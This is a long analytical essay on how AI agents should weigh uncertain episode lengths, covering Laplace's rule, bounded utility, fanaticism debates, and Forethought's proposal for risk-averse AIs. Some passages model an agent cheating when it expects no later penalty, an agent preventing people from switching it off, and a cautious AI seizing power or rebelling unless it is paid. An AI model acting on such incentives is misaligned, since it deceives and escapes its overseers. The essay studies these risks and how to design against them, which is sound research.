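No trained system runs Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. If a trained agent has beliefs about the length of its episode, they come from the episodes it went through and from whatever it learned from its training text about how people use such systems.

Suppose an agent went through a million episodes, and every one ended at step 10. Mandal and colleagues give an algorithm for agents that don't know the distribution of episode lengths. It sets the survival probability of each step to the share of past episodes that reached it, so it would give step 11 a weight of zero.

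Laplace's rule is more cautious. It treats every possible frequency of exceptions as equally likely, so after n cases without an exception, the estimated chance of one next time is 1/(n + 2). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the rule as reasonable but controversial. After a million short episodes, the estimated chance that the next one will run longer is about one in a million. The long branch must then exceed about 6 million steps for investing to be worthwhile.

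Even that favors investing, because it assumes that any exception would last millions of steps. Suppose instead that the length of an episode that gets past step 10 follows Gott's rule, up to a cap. For investing to be worthwhile, the cap would have to be a number with about 260,000 digits.

Training also acts on behaviour directly. An agent that invests at the first step collects 4 in each of those million episodes when it could have collected 10, so training pushes it towards earning, regardless of what it believes about episode length. Given this training history, the critic seems clearly right.

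The answer to the critic is that Laplace's rule assumes the next episode comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and deployment is a new kind of case. Someone who has sat a hundred one-hour practice exams knows a lot about how long the next one will take but almost nothing about how long the job that follows will last. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith reports that people worried about scheming see a similar gap from the developers' side. They care most about what a model does once it is no longer in a test, and they don't think developers can test for this by adding one more unfamiliar input.

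I think the exam is only a partial reply, though, because it removes the bound of one in a million without providing a replacement. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in deployment now and a 10% chance that a deployment lasts 10,000 steps. The probability that it is in a deployment that long is then 0.1%, which is above the break-even of 0.06%, so the agent invests. If it instead thinks the chance of being in deployment is 0.1%, it doesn't invest.

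Developers have some influence over how long an agent should expect to run. If they include long episodes in training, the agent will learn to invest when investing is worthwhile. If they never run a deployed system for longer than its training episodes, the short-sighted habits it learned in training remain correct, although an agent that doubts the limit may still give some weight to the possibility of a longer run.

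### Should probability fall as the stakes rise?

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a limit that doesn't depend on counting past cases. He was responding to Yudkowsky's example of a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. Hanson reasoned that out of N people, only a few can be in a position to decide the fate of all N, so the probability of being in that position should fall in inverse proportion to N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*.

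If the agent applied the penalty to episodes, it would give a long branch of L steps a probability of at most about 1/L. The expected gain from investing would then stay below 1 however large L became, while the expected loss would stay close to 6, so the agent would never invest at the first step.

Yudkowsky worries that such an agent could become impossible to persuade. In his story, the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the listener still refuses to believe that so many lives are at stake, because no evidence that fits into a human brain could overcome so small a prior. Yudkowsky then notices that the listener might pay anyway. If the sight is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the tiny probability that he is telling the truth rises a billionfold, and the expected benefit comes to about a billion lives. The listener's decision then depends on the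 strength of the evidence and no longer on the number of lives claimed.

This makes the penalty a weak defence against the horizon argument. An agent that starts by giving the long branch a probability of 1/L will invest after seeing evidence only a little more than six times as likely in a long episode as in a short one. Instructions that mention a deadline next month might be enough.

Hanson's reasoning also fits episodes badly. Only one of the 10,000 steps in the long branch is the first, so an agent that imagines landing on a random step has a one in 10,000 chance of landing on the first step there, compared with one in 10 in the short branch. Adjusting for this alone cuts the probability of the long branch from 1% to about 0.001%, too low to justify investing. But the long branch also has a thousand times as many steps to land on, which cancels the adjustment. Caves makes the same correction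 to a faulty derivation of Gott's rule by weighting each duration by its length.

A direct count gives the same answer. If one episode in a hundred is long, one first step in a hundred belongs to a long episode, and an agent that applied the penalty would be wrong about its own situation. The penalty is more appealing when no such frequencies exist and the long branch is only hypothetical. Yudkowsky thinks it must be combined with a simplicity prior for the sums to converge, and he calls the whole problem wide open.

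### Waiting to find out

An agent might avoid the question of priors by waiting. The standing example doesn't allow this, but suppose the investment is still available after step 10. An agent that waits earns 10 in the short branch. In the long branch it invests at step 11 and ends with 19,974, only 10 less than if it had invested at once. Waiting has an expected value of 209.6, against 203.8 for investing immediately.

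Investing at once gains 10 over waiting if the episode is long and loses 6 if it is short, so it is better only if the probability of a long episode is above 37.5%. That threshold is the same whether a long episode lasts a thousand steps or a billion.

A small risk of losing the offer restores the argument for acting as if the future is long. If the offer has less than about a 94% chance of still being open at step 11, the agent should invest at once. If the long branch lasts a million steps, that threshold rises to about 99.94%, because the agent loses more by missing the offer when its future is longer.

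An agent seems unable to postpone gaming its training, because it can't go back after its release and behave well in training. But whether good behaviour requires a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants reward in the current episode usually gets it by behaving well. It faces a trade-off only when misbehaviour would get it more of what it wants in the short run.

In that case, the safe option is the reverse of the one in the investment example. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step for honest work and can cheat once, at any step, for an extra 6, after which its developers catch it and it earns nothing more. If it waits, it can still cheat later, but it can't undo cheating, so the safe option is to keep working honestly.

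An agent certain that its episode lasts ten steps would cheat at step 10. If there is a 1% chance that the episode continues to step 10,000, cheating at step 10 gains 6 and gives up an expected 99.9, so the agent refrains. The break-even probability is 0.06%, the same as for investing at the first step. In 99 of 100 episodes, the agent reaches the end at step 10 without cheating, so developers who ran only short episodes would see no cheating. In a long episode, the agent cheats at step 10,000 because it has no later rewards to lose.

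This depends on the agent losing its future if it cheats. An agent that cares only about its current episode has no reason to avoid being retrained afterwards, so the penalty has to come within the long episode itself. Detection is also uncertain, and if the agent thinks there is less than about a 6% chance that cheating will end its run, it should cheat at step 10 after all.

An agent that can never tell that the end is near may wait forever. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward rises towards 1 the longer it waits. With a known lifetime it collects at the last step, but with an endless one it never collects. Similarly, the agent that can cheat never does so if its episode has a constant chance of ending below one in seven per step, because the expected loss from cheating then exceeds 6 at every step.

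## Whether a ceiling on utility removes the effect

The replies so far were attempts to lower the probability of the long branch. One can instead accept that probability and deny that the long branch is worth so much. The agent in the running example values its ten-thousandth unit of reward as much as its first. If extra reward mattered less the more the agent already had, a long future would be worth much less to it.

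A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The function is bounded if no amount of reward can raise utility above some ceiling.

A limit on the reward per step doesn't put a ceiling on utility, because an agent that never earns more than 2 per step can still reach any total if its episode lasts long enough. Averaging the reward over the steps would limit utility, but it would also give the agent an entirely different attitude to episode length. Capping the length doesn't help much either. If no episode lasts more than 10,000 steps, the investing agent can never collect more than 19,984, which is a ceiling of a sort, but it still invests.

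### The same investment under a ceiling

A simple bounded utility function is

U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k)

where R is the total reward in the episode and k is a scale that sets how quickly utility levels off. Utility is 0 with no reward, 0.63 with a reward of k and 0.95 with a reward of 3k. It never quite reaches 1.

With k at 10, an agent in the short branch gets a utility of 0.63 from earning and 0.33 from investing. In the long branch, both plans bring it within 10^−434 of the ceiling. Investing lowers its utility by 0.30 in the short branch and gains practically nothing in the long one, so the agent keeps earning. It would invest only if it thought the chance of a short episode was below one in 10^433.

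With k at 10,000, the result is different.

| | 10 steps (probability 0.99) | 10,000 steps (probability 0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep earning | 0.0010 | 0.632 | 0.0073 |
| Invest | 0.0004 | 0.864 | 0.0090 |

This agent's utility also has a ceiling, but ten steps of reward leave it far below that ceiling, so most of the utility it could gain is still in the long branch. Its break-even probability is about 0.26%, compared with 0.06% for an agent that adds up its reward.

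| Scale k | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.2% |
| 2,000 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.26% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% |
| No ceiling | 0.06% |

If the long branch has a 1% probability, the agent invests when k is above about 5,000, half the length of the long branch. A ceiling on utility therefore removes the effect only if utility levels off early.

A ceiling on utility is a strong reply if utility levels off early. Because utility lies between 0 and 1, a branch with probability p can't change the difference in expected utility between two plans by more than p. With k at 10, investing lowers utility by 0.30 in the short branch, so no long branch with a probability below 23% could justify it, however long or rewarding. Without a ceiling, the break-even probability keeps falling as the long branch gets longer. With k at 10,000, it falls to a minimum of about 0.24% when the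 long branch lasts about 6,900 steps, then rises. It reaches 93% when the long branch lasts 100,000 steps, because the agent would end up close to its ceiling without investing. A ceiling also gives every plan a finite expected utility, which is why de Blanc suggested one.

Diminishing returns without a ceiling don't remove the effect if the possible future is long enough. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, so that utility grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The break-even probability is then 2.7%, so the agent turns down the investment at 1%. But if the long branch lasts a million steps, the break-even probability falls to 0.28% and the agent invests.

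### Why avoiding recklessness takes a ceiling

An agent is reckless if it would trade any sure gain for any nonzero probability, however small, of a large enough finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that an agent maximizing expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit.

If value has no upper limit, then for any sure gain x and any probability p > 0, some prize y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x. A chance p of winning y then has a higher expected value than x, so the agent takes the gamble. If instead no prize is worth more than n times as much as x, a gamble with a probability below 1/n can never beat x, and the agent isn't reckless.

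With k at 10, a reward of 10 already has a utility of 0.63 out of a maximum of 1, so the agent would never give up a sure 10 for a prize with a probability below 63%. With k at 10,000, a large enough prize can be worth about a thousand times as much as a reward of 10, so the agent will still invest, giving up the sure 10 for a chance as small as about 0.1%.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) distinguishes two possible reasons for a ceiling on utility. One is that nothing is good enough to be worth some sacrifices at very long odds. The other is that outcomes can keep getting better without limit, but the numbers an agent should use to weigh risks level off. The distinction matters for what is good, but much less for predicting what an agent will do, because both ideas can lead to the same choices.

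### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas call the alternative to recklessness "timidity." At some point, a timid agent won't accept a slightly lower probability of winning, no matter how much larger the prize. They find several problems with timidity.

If value has a ceiling, the value of helping people can depend on things that nobody can affect. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the ceiling. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe.

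Another version of the argument doesn't need a world near its ceiling. Suppose one option has a tiny probability of creating some number of lives, and another has a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many. The second is clearly better. Now suppose that, in exactly the cases where the second option would succeed, the smaller number of lives exists in another galaxy whichever option is chosen. Counting everyone, the first option gives a slightly higher probability of the smaller number, and the second gives a slightly lower probability of a vastly larger one. In some such case, a timid theory implies that the second option isn't better.

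Behind this objection is the principle that adding the same distant events to both options shouldn't change which is better. Russell argues that the principle can't be used this way, because it conflicts with recklessness as well. His proof uses three lotteries:

- For lottery W, flip a coin until it lands heads. Create 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on.
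- Lottery X adds one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life. If it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus 1.
- Lottery Y is the same as X with the two sides of the extra coin swapped.

X creates 1 life with probability one half, 3 with probability one quarter and 7 with probability one eighth. W creates one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X and, by the same reasoning, better than Y. According to the principle, getting W's result in each of two galaxies must then be better than getting X's in one and Y's in the other. But however the coins land, one of X and Y creates 1 life and the other creates one fewer than twice W's number, so together they create exactly as many lives as W does across the two galaxies. The principle therefore implies that an outcome is better than itself.

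This greatly weakens the objection, though Russell doesn't conclude that ceilings are right. He shows that narrower versions of the principle can still support recklessness, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

The next drawback is extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss with an hour of misery on tails and 10^10 years of happy life on heads. If 10^10 years is already very close to the ceiling, it would be wrong to accept one more second of misery on tails in exchange for 10^80 years of happy life on heads. An agent with k = 10 shows the same caution at small stakes, since it prefers a sure reward of 7 to an even chance of a million.

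A ceiling on utility doesn't stop an agent from preferring long shots. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records showing that life was always this good, but they can't quite rule out that a past generation faked them. They can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive, which works if the records are true, or a similar benefit for a few people, which works only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is so near the ceiling that the first benefit adds almost no utility. The second option can therefore have higher expected utility, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

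### When the agent doesn't know what it has earned

Like the historians of that utopia, an AI agent that has lost track of its earlier reward doesn't know how close it is to its ceiling.

Another bounded utility function, R/(R + 10), also starts at 0 and levels off at 1. With this function, an agent that has earned nothing invests only if the long branch has a probability above 99.8%. If the agent has already earned 10,000, losing 6 barely lowers its utility, and the break-even probability drops to 0.36%. When the long branch has a 1% probability, only the richer agent invests.

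Suppose the agent is almost certain it has earned 10,000 but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has earned nothing. Its break-even probability is 56%, so it doesn't invest. The unlikely case in which it has earned nothing determines its choice, much as the unlikely long episode did for the agent without a ceiling.

With an exponential utility function, earlier earnings shrink every difference in utility by the same proportion, so they don't affect which plan is better. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, recommends the function partly for this reason in its essay *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). It notes that among expected-utility maximizers, only agents with this function and agents indifferent to risk make the same choices whatever independent gains or losses they have elsewhere.

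Independence matters here because an agent that has lost count of its steps can have earned a great deal only if it is in the long branch. Its past earnings therefore depend on which branch it is in, and the long branch counts for less because the agent has already earned more there. Beckstead and Thomas's distant galaxy isn't independent either, since the lives there exist only if the better option succeeds.

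### Losses and security

The exponential function has a ceiling but no floor. When an agent can lose reward, the function can make a long future matter more.

An agent that adds up its reward stops pressing the button when the later loss of 10 has a probability above 10%. With the exponential utility function and k at 10, the threshold is about 6%. If the later loss is 100, the threshold is 1% for the agent that adds up its reward and about 0.0005% with the exponential function, because utility drops faster and faster as losses grow.

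A floor on utility would solve this, but Beckstead and Thomas think a floor is harder to defend than a ceiling. An extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. An agent close to its floor would also take wild gambles, since it would have almost no utility left to lose.

Forethought says that without a floor on utility, an AI that cares only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would also slightly raise the risk of a truly hellish future. In the extreme, it might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints. It thinks this risk aversion works better in an AI that aims to follow instructions within limits.

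An agent close to its utility ceiling has little reason to earn more reward, but it may still work hard to protect what it has. Suppose k is 10 and the agent has already earned a reward of 100. All the reward it could still earn would add less than 0.00005 to its utility. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will erase its record of reward at the end, preventing that is worth about 0.01, over 200 times as much.

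A long episode gives more time for things to go wrong. If each step carries a 0.01% chance of an accident that permanently wipes out the agent's reward, the chance of an accident is about 0.1% in a ten-step episode and 63% in a 10,000-step one. At the start of an episode, the agent's expected loss from the long branch is about ten times its expected loss from the short branch, although the long branch has a probability of only 1%. A ceiling limits how much reward the agent will give up for safety. With k at 10, it would give up only about 0.2 of its first ten units of reward to remove the risk. But it would still take any precaution that sacrifices very little reward, and preventing people from switching it off might be one.

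Forethought considers a similar worry, that a cautious AI might seize power to make itself safe, since a takeover would let it reduce the chance of a disaster to almost nothing. Forethought replies that such an AI cares almost as much about making a disaster less severe as about preventing one, and that even a modest payment would help it do the former. The AI would therefore cooperate as long as it thought payment was more likely than a successful takeover.

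A related worry is that even an AI that spends its pay on what it wants can't control what happens afterwards, and a cautious AI dislikes that uncertainty. Forethought calculates that this gives the AI only a very slight reason to rebel, which a slightly larger payment would outweigh. Both replies depend on how likely the AI thinks a rebellion is to succeed, and they fail if it is nearly certain of success.

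### Training AI systems to be satisfied with less

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to have this utility function over money, computing power and other resources. In its example, which uses a scale of $100, an AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and that there is a 51% chance its developers would pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, even though a successful rebellion could win it the universe. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it trusted the offer completely.

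The payment the AI wants grows in proportion to the scale. At a scale of $1 million, it is about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable system. If the scale is very small, the AI may steal instead of cooperating. For example, if it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, it will cooperate at a scale of $100 but steal at a scale below about $14.

Forethought converts the $394 into a wage of about ten cents a day, assuming the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year. Much of the value of that wage therefore lies years ahead. An AI that expects its pay to stop tomorrow would value the wage far less, so developers who don't know how long the AI expects to run could easily offer too little, a problem that a single payment avoids.

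A long future can also make a cautious agent willing to gamble again, because luck tends to even out over many gambles. Someone who turns down a single favourable bet may reasonably accept a hundred of them. Forethought points out that an agent with the exponential utility function doesn't do this. If it would reject each of several independent gambles offered alone, it would also reject them as a package.

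Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce this kind of caution. Developers can train on small gambles, but the caution has to hold when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports an experiment that used several methods to make a small open model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

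Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the character they wanted in short first-person statements, such as that the model is risk-averse about the resources it controls. The statements included the exponential function with a scale of $100. The researchers then trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to act, without the statements, the way copies of the same models acted when given them. The training used open-ended situations, not the multiple-choice gambles of the main test.

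The two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the test's format, for instance by hiding the gamble inside a larger task or replacing numerical odds with words, the best version of each Qwen model chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original test. On Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble close to the dividing line.

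The training also strengthened all four models' preference for myopic reward, which was the largest consistent unintended change. This preference might make a model care less about a long branch, but it was measured with questionnaires, and a model's answers about itself may not predict what it does in a long task. The main tests asked models to choose between imaginary gambles, and no experiment can safely offer a model a real chance to take over. In the *Risk Averse AIs* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the proposal was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were good enough to make it worth trying.

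Developers could also work with preferences that a model already has. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a model what it wants when that takes few resources, as long as the model hasn't been caught behaving dangerously and satisfying it doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. The essay mainly considers a model that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores so badly that it cuts corners on safety research. Satisfying the wish for high scores might free it to do the research properly. The essay presents this as a fallback and says that developers should first try to avoid unintended motives.

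Satisfying one preference doesn't satisfy an agent that has others. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who needs oxygen and also wants to improve the world. The need for oxygen is easily met, but the person is still insatiable on the whole because the wish to improve the world may never be satisfied.

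In the standing example, a small unbounded term in the agent's utility is enough to make it invest. If the bounded part is the exponential function with k = 10, the first unit of reward gives the agent 0.095 from that part. The agent invests if the unbounded part adds 0.0032 for every unit of reward, or 0.00003 if the long branch lasts a million steps.

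## Whether small chances of a long future should count in full

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger gets five dollars from an expected-value maximizer by claiming that an enormous number of lives depend on it. A critic can say that the investing agent reasons the same way. It gives up nearly certain reward for a very unlikely future, only because that future would be so large. If paying the stranger is foolish, investing looks foolish too. This critic accepts the agent's probabilities and its unbounded utility for reward, but denies that a very small probability should get its full weight.

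### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas begin their paper with a story in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and you accept again. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so your expected number of years grows 9.99-fold. After an hour and 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

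Each trade looks like a bargain, but hardly anyone would swap the first ticket directly for the last. Beckstead and Thomas show that the conflict doesn't depend on the devil's numbers. Start with any sure payoff, and suppose that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Then:

1. Some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is better than the sure one.
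2. Some still larger payoff with probability 0.999² is better than that, and so on for every later trade.
3. A finite number of trades brings the probability below any positive number you choose. Reaching 1% takes about 4,600 trades, and reaching one in a billion takes about 20,700.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last gamble is therefore better than the sure payoff.

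The conclusion is recklessness, which other philosophers call fanaticism. One way to avoid it is timidity, the view that no increase in the prize makes up for certain slight drops in probability. Another is to deny the principle in step 4, so that a chain of improvements may end in something no better than where it began. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up that principle, but they think readers could fairly take the idea more seriously, because the new problems they raise are all for timidity and recklessness.

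A timid person might defend protecting a huge payoff that is nearly certain, so Beckstead and Thomas give a raffle in which the payoff is unlikely from the start. You have a 10% chance of winning, and a winning ticket saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the ticket is changed so that, if it wins, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement. So is the next change, which raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. A timid theory has to say that in some case like this the final raffle is no better than the first, although every change improved it.

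### What it costs to refuse

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that refusing a tiny chance of an enormous good is worse than taking it. In his example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to one that studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Giving to the research has some tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he identifies four problems with rejecting fanaticism, none of which depends on accepting expected value theory.

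One cost is having to turn down trades like the devil's. Wilkinson concedes that someone might think this a small price.

Rejecting fanaticism also means accepting one of two odd results. Suppose you prefer a sure value v to a probability ε of any prize, however large. If you would take the gamble over some smaller sure value, say v/1,000, then your ranking depends on scale, because multiplying both the sure value and the prize by 1,000 reverses it. The agent with a utility ceiling and k = 10 turns down the standing investment when each step gives a reward of 1, but accepts it when every reward is a thousandth as large. Wilkinson thinks this dependence on scale makes no sense for moral value, which has no natural unit. It seems more tolerable in an agent trained on a reward signal, because its developers chose a unit.

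If you would turn down the gamble for any sure positive value, however small, you avoid that problem but get another. If you divide the probabilities between ε and 1 into tiny steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise you could trade your way down from certainty to ε, as with the devil.

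### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's next argument against rejecting fanaticism draws on an old objection in population ethics. Some theories rank worlds by the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. Under these theories, whether it is good to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. Adding up happiness instead of averaging it avoids this absurd result, but Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism brings it back.

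If you care about the total value of the world, including its past, then a ceiling on utility can make what you should do today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. With a ceiling, adding the same amount of past value to every outcome can change which option you prefer. The same happens in Beckstead and Thomas's example of distant galaxies.

Suppose instead that adding a fixed amount never changes your ranking. You still don't know how much value ancient Egypt contained. Call the unknown amount B. You are really choosing between v plus B and the gamble plus B. Pick any level of total value, u, and compare the chances of reaching it:

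- With the sure option, the world reaches u if B is at least u − v.
- With the gamble, the world reaches u if B is at least u. It also reaches u if B is lower and you win a prize large enough to make up the difference.

The sure option does better when B falls in the narrow band between u − v and u, while the gamble does better when B is below that band and you win the prize. The gamble is at least as likely to reach u if the probability that B falls in the band is no more than ε times the probability that B is below u.

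If this is true at every level u, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure option to reach any level, and more likely to reach some. The gamble then stochastically dominates the sure option, and under nearly all theories, even ones that disagree about risk, you should prefer the dominant option. The condition holds if your uncertainty about B is spread widely enough in both directions. Wilkinson uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails that thin out slowly. Its scale is the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies, and he notes that a scale of v/ε is enough. If you give up 6 for a 1% chance of a large prize, a scale of 600 is enough. For a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure is 6 billion.

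So you turn down the gamble when you know what happened in Egypt, but you must accept it if you are unsure enough, even though your choice can't affect Egypt.

Wilkinson's last argument uses the Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists know much less. Suppose that years of digging would tell you exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, knowing it would lead you to turn down the gamble. Yet until you dig, you must accept the gamble, even though you already know you would turn it down after the research.

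### Fanatics have the same trouble

Russell argues that fanaticism is inconsistent with the principle behind the Indus Valley case, roughly that your preferences now should match the ones you know you would have after learning more.

A gamble constructed by Beckstead and Thomas shows how a fanatic can violate this principle. Fanaticism implies that for any payoff, there is a larger one such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for sure. There is then a still larger payoff such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for sure, and so on. Suppose a single gamble gives a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on. This gamble is better than every result it could produce. Now suppose there are two independent copies of it, A and B. Whatever result you learned B had produced, you would trade that result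 for A, so by the principle you should prefer A now. By the same reasoning, you should prefer B to A, but you can't prefer each to the other.

Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness. Russell notes that a narrower version of the principle, together with stronger assumptions elsewhere, can support fanaticism again. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) continued the debate in *Ethics*.

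Fanaticism also creates a problem for agents with uncertain horizons. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some long finite life to any sure reward, so it must also prefer the same tiny chance of an endless life. If it gives any positive probability to an episode that never ends, it will prefer that possibility to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably use nearly all their resources looking for it. Each failure would make them slightly more certain that it was impossible, but they would never stop searching and build a utopia instead.

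### An argument from rescue

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument for fanaticism that applies only to saving lives. A volcano threatens two islands, one with one inhabitant and one with four. You have the only rescue boat and can go to only one island. You are certain to be able to reach the first, but the sea around the second is calm enough only a third of the time.

Now suppose you don't know which of the five people is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. If you head for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of being saved, or 3/15. If you head for the large one, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and the sea has a 1/3 chance of being calm, so each has a 4/15 chance of being saved. Going to the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems the better choice. If it doesn't matter which people you save, it is also the better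 choice when you know who lives where.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the probability of reaching the large one is p, then going to the large island is better whenever pm is greater than n, however small p is.

The argument is clever because nobody on the islands has to bet on an unlikely outcome. Each person compares a smaller chance of survival with a larger one, and even someone who ignores tiny probabilities can prefer the larger. Kowalczyk thinks it would be implausible to ignore the unlikely rescue when adding everything up, since none of the people affected could reasonably ignore it.

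The argument would apply to an agent whose goal was to save as many people as possible, but it doesn't apply to one that cares only about its own reward. The investing agent has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large gain for itself, a trade-off Kowalczyk's islanders don't face.

Kowalczyk also explains why people may be right to hesitate over particular long shots even if fanaticism is true. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's margin of error is 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

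### A line between ordinary gambles and long shots

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that rationality requires you to reject stochastically dominated options and leaves most other choices about risk up to you. On its own, this rule would let you take a sure 10 over a 99% chance of a million, because the sure 10 isn't dominated. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is always unsure how much value there is elsewhere, and this background uncertainty can make an ordinary favourable gamble dominant. Gambles that are favourable only because of tiny probabilities of huge payoffs need much more background uncertainty to become dominant, so turning them down is often permissible.

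The standing investment is an ordinary gamble. Suppose the agent also counts value elsewhere, and its uncertainty about that value follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 4,000 units of reward. For any total, the agent is then at least as likely to reach it by investing as by earning. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks a rational person's uncertainty about the universe is wide enough to make many gambles required at probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower.

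None of this binds an agent that counts only the reward of its own episode and can't earn less than zero. The sure option then always has the better chance of reaching the lowest totals, so the gamble can't dominate it. Wilkinson's case is also weaker against such an agent, because what happened in ancient Egypt doesn't affect its total. An agent that has lost track of its earlier reward is unsure about a past that does count, but that reward can't be below zero either, so the gamble still can't dominate.

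*Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, also defends a middle position. It argues that rejecting all long shots conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that any outcome could be better or worse. It proposes that people who dislike fanaticism leave some preferences open, so that a long shot can be neither better nor worse than the sure thing.

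### Treating small chances as zero

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea more recently. An agent that follows this rule ignores the stranger in Pascal's mugging, however many lives he mentions.

Smith argues that nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision, so any decision rule has to allow a small margin of error. Everyone agrees that you may ignore outcomes with probability zero, so given that margin, you may also ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin too. If you may ignore probabilities below some ε, you may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them. He adds that Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely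 outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, because luck evens out, but that we each live only once, and not long enough to expect extremely unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable when only your own life is at stake. He finds it less convincing for moral choices, because many people make them, and their luck can even out across the world.

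An agent that makes the standing investment repeatedly soon becomes very likely to gain overall. One long episode makes up for the losses in 1,664 short ones. If the agent invested in 1,664 separate episodes, the chance that none would be long, leaving it worse off, is about one in 18 million. If the long branch instead had a probability of one in a billion, the agent would need billions of episodes to be fairly confident of seeing even one long episode.

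Beckstead and Thomas point out that giving small probabilities less weight isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a cautious agent squares the probability of doing better than its worst outcome, so that a 1% chance counts as 0.01%. It turns down the standing investment, but would accept it if the long branch lasted more than about 60,000 steps. To rule out fanaticism, the agent has to give some positive probabilities no weight or have a ceiling on its utility.

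### Where to cut

Ignoring unlikely outcomes requires deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000. In the standing example, the long branch has a probability of 1%, so it counts. Now suppose the agent thinks a long episode is equally likely to last any number of steps from 5,001 to 15,000. Each of these 10,000 lengths has a probability of one in a million, so the agent ignores them all, concludes that the episode will certainly end at step 10, and keeps earning.

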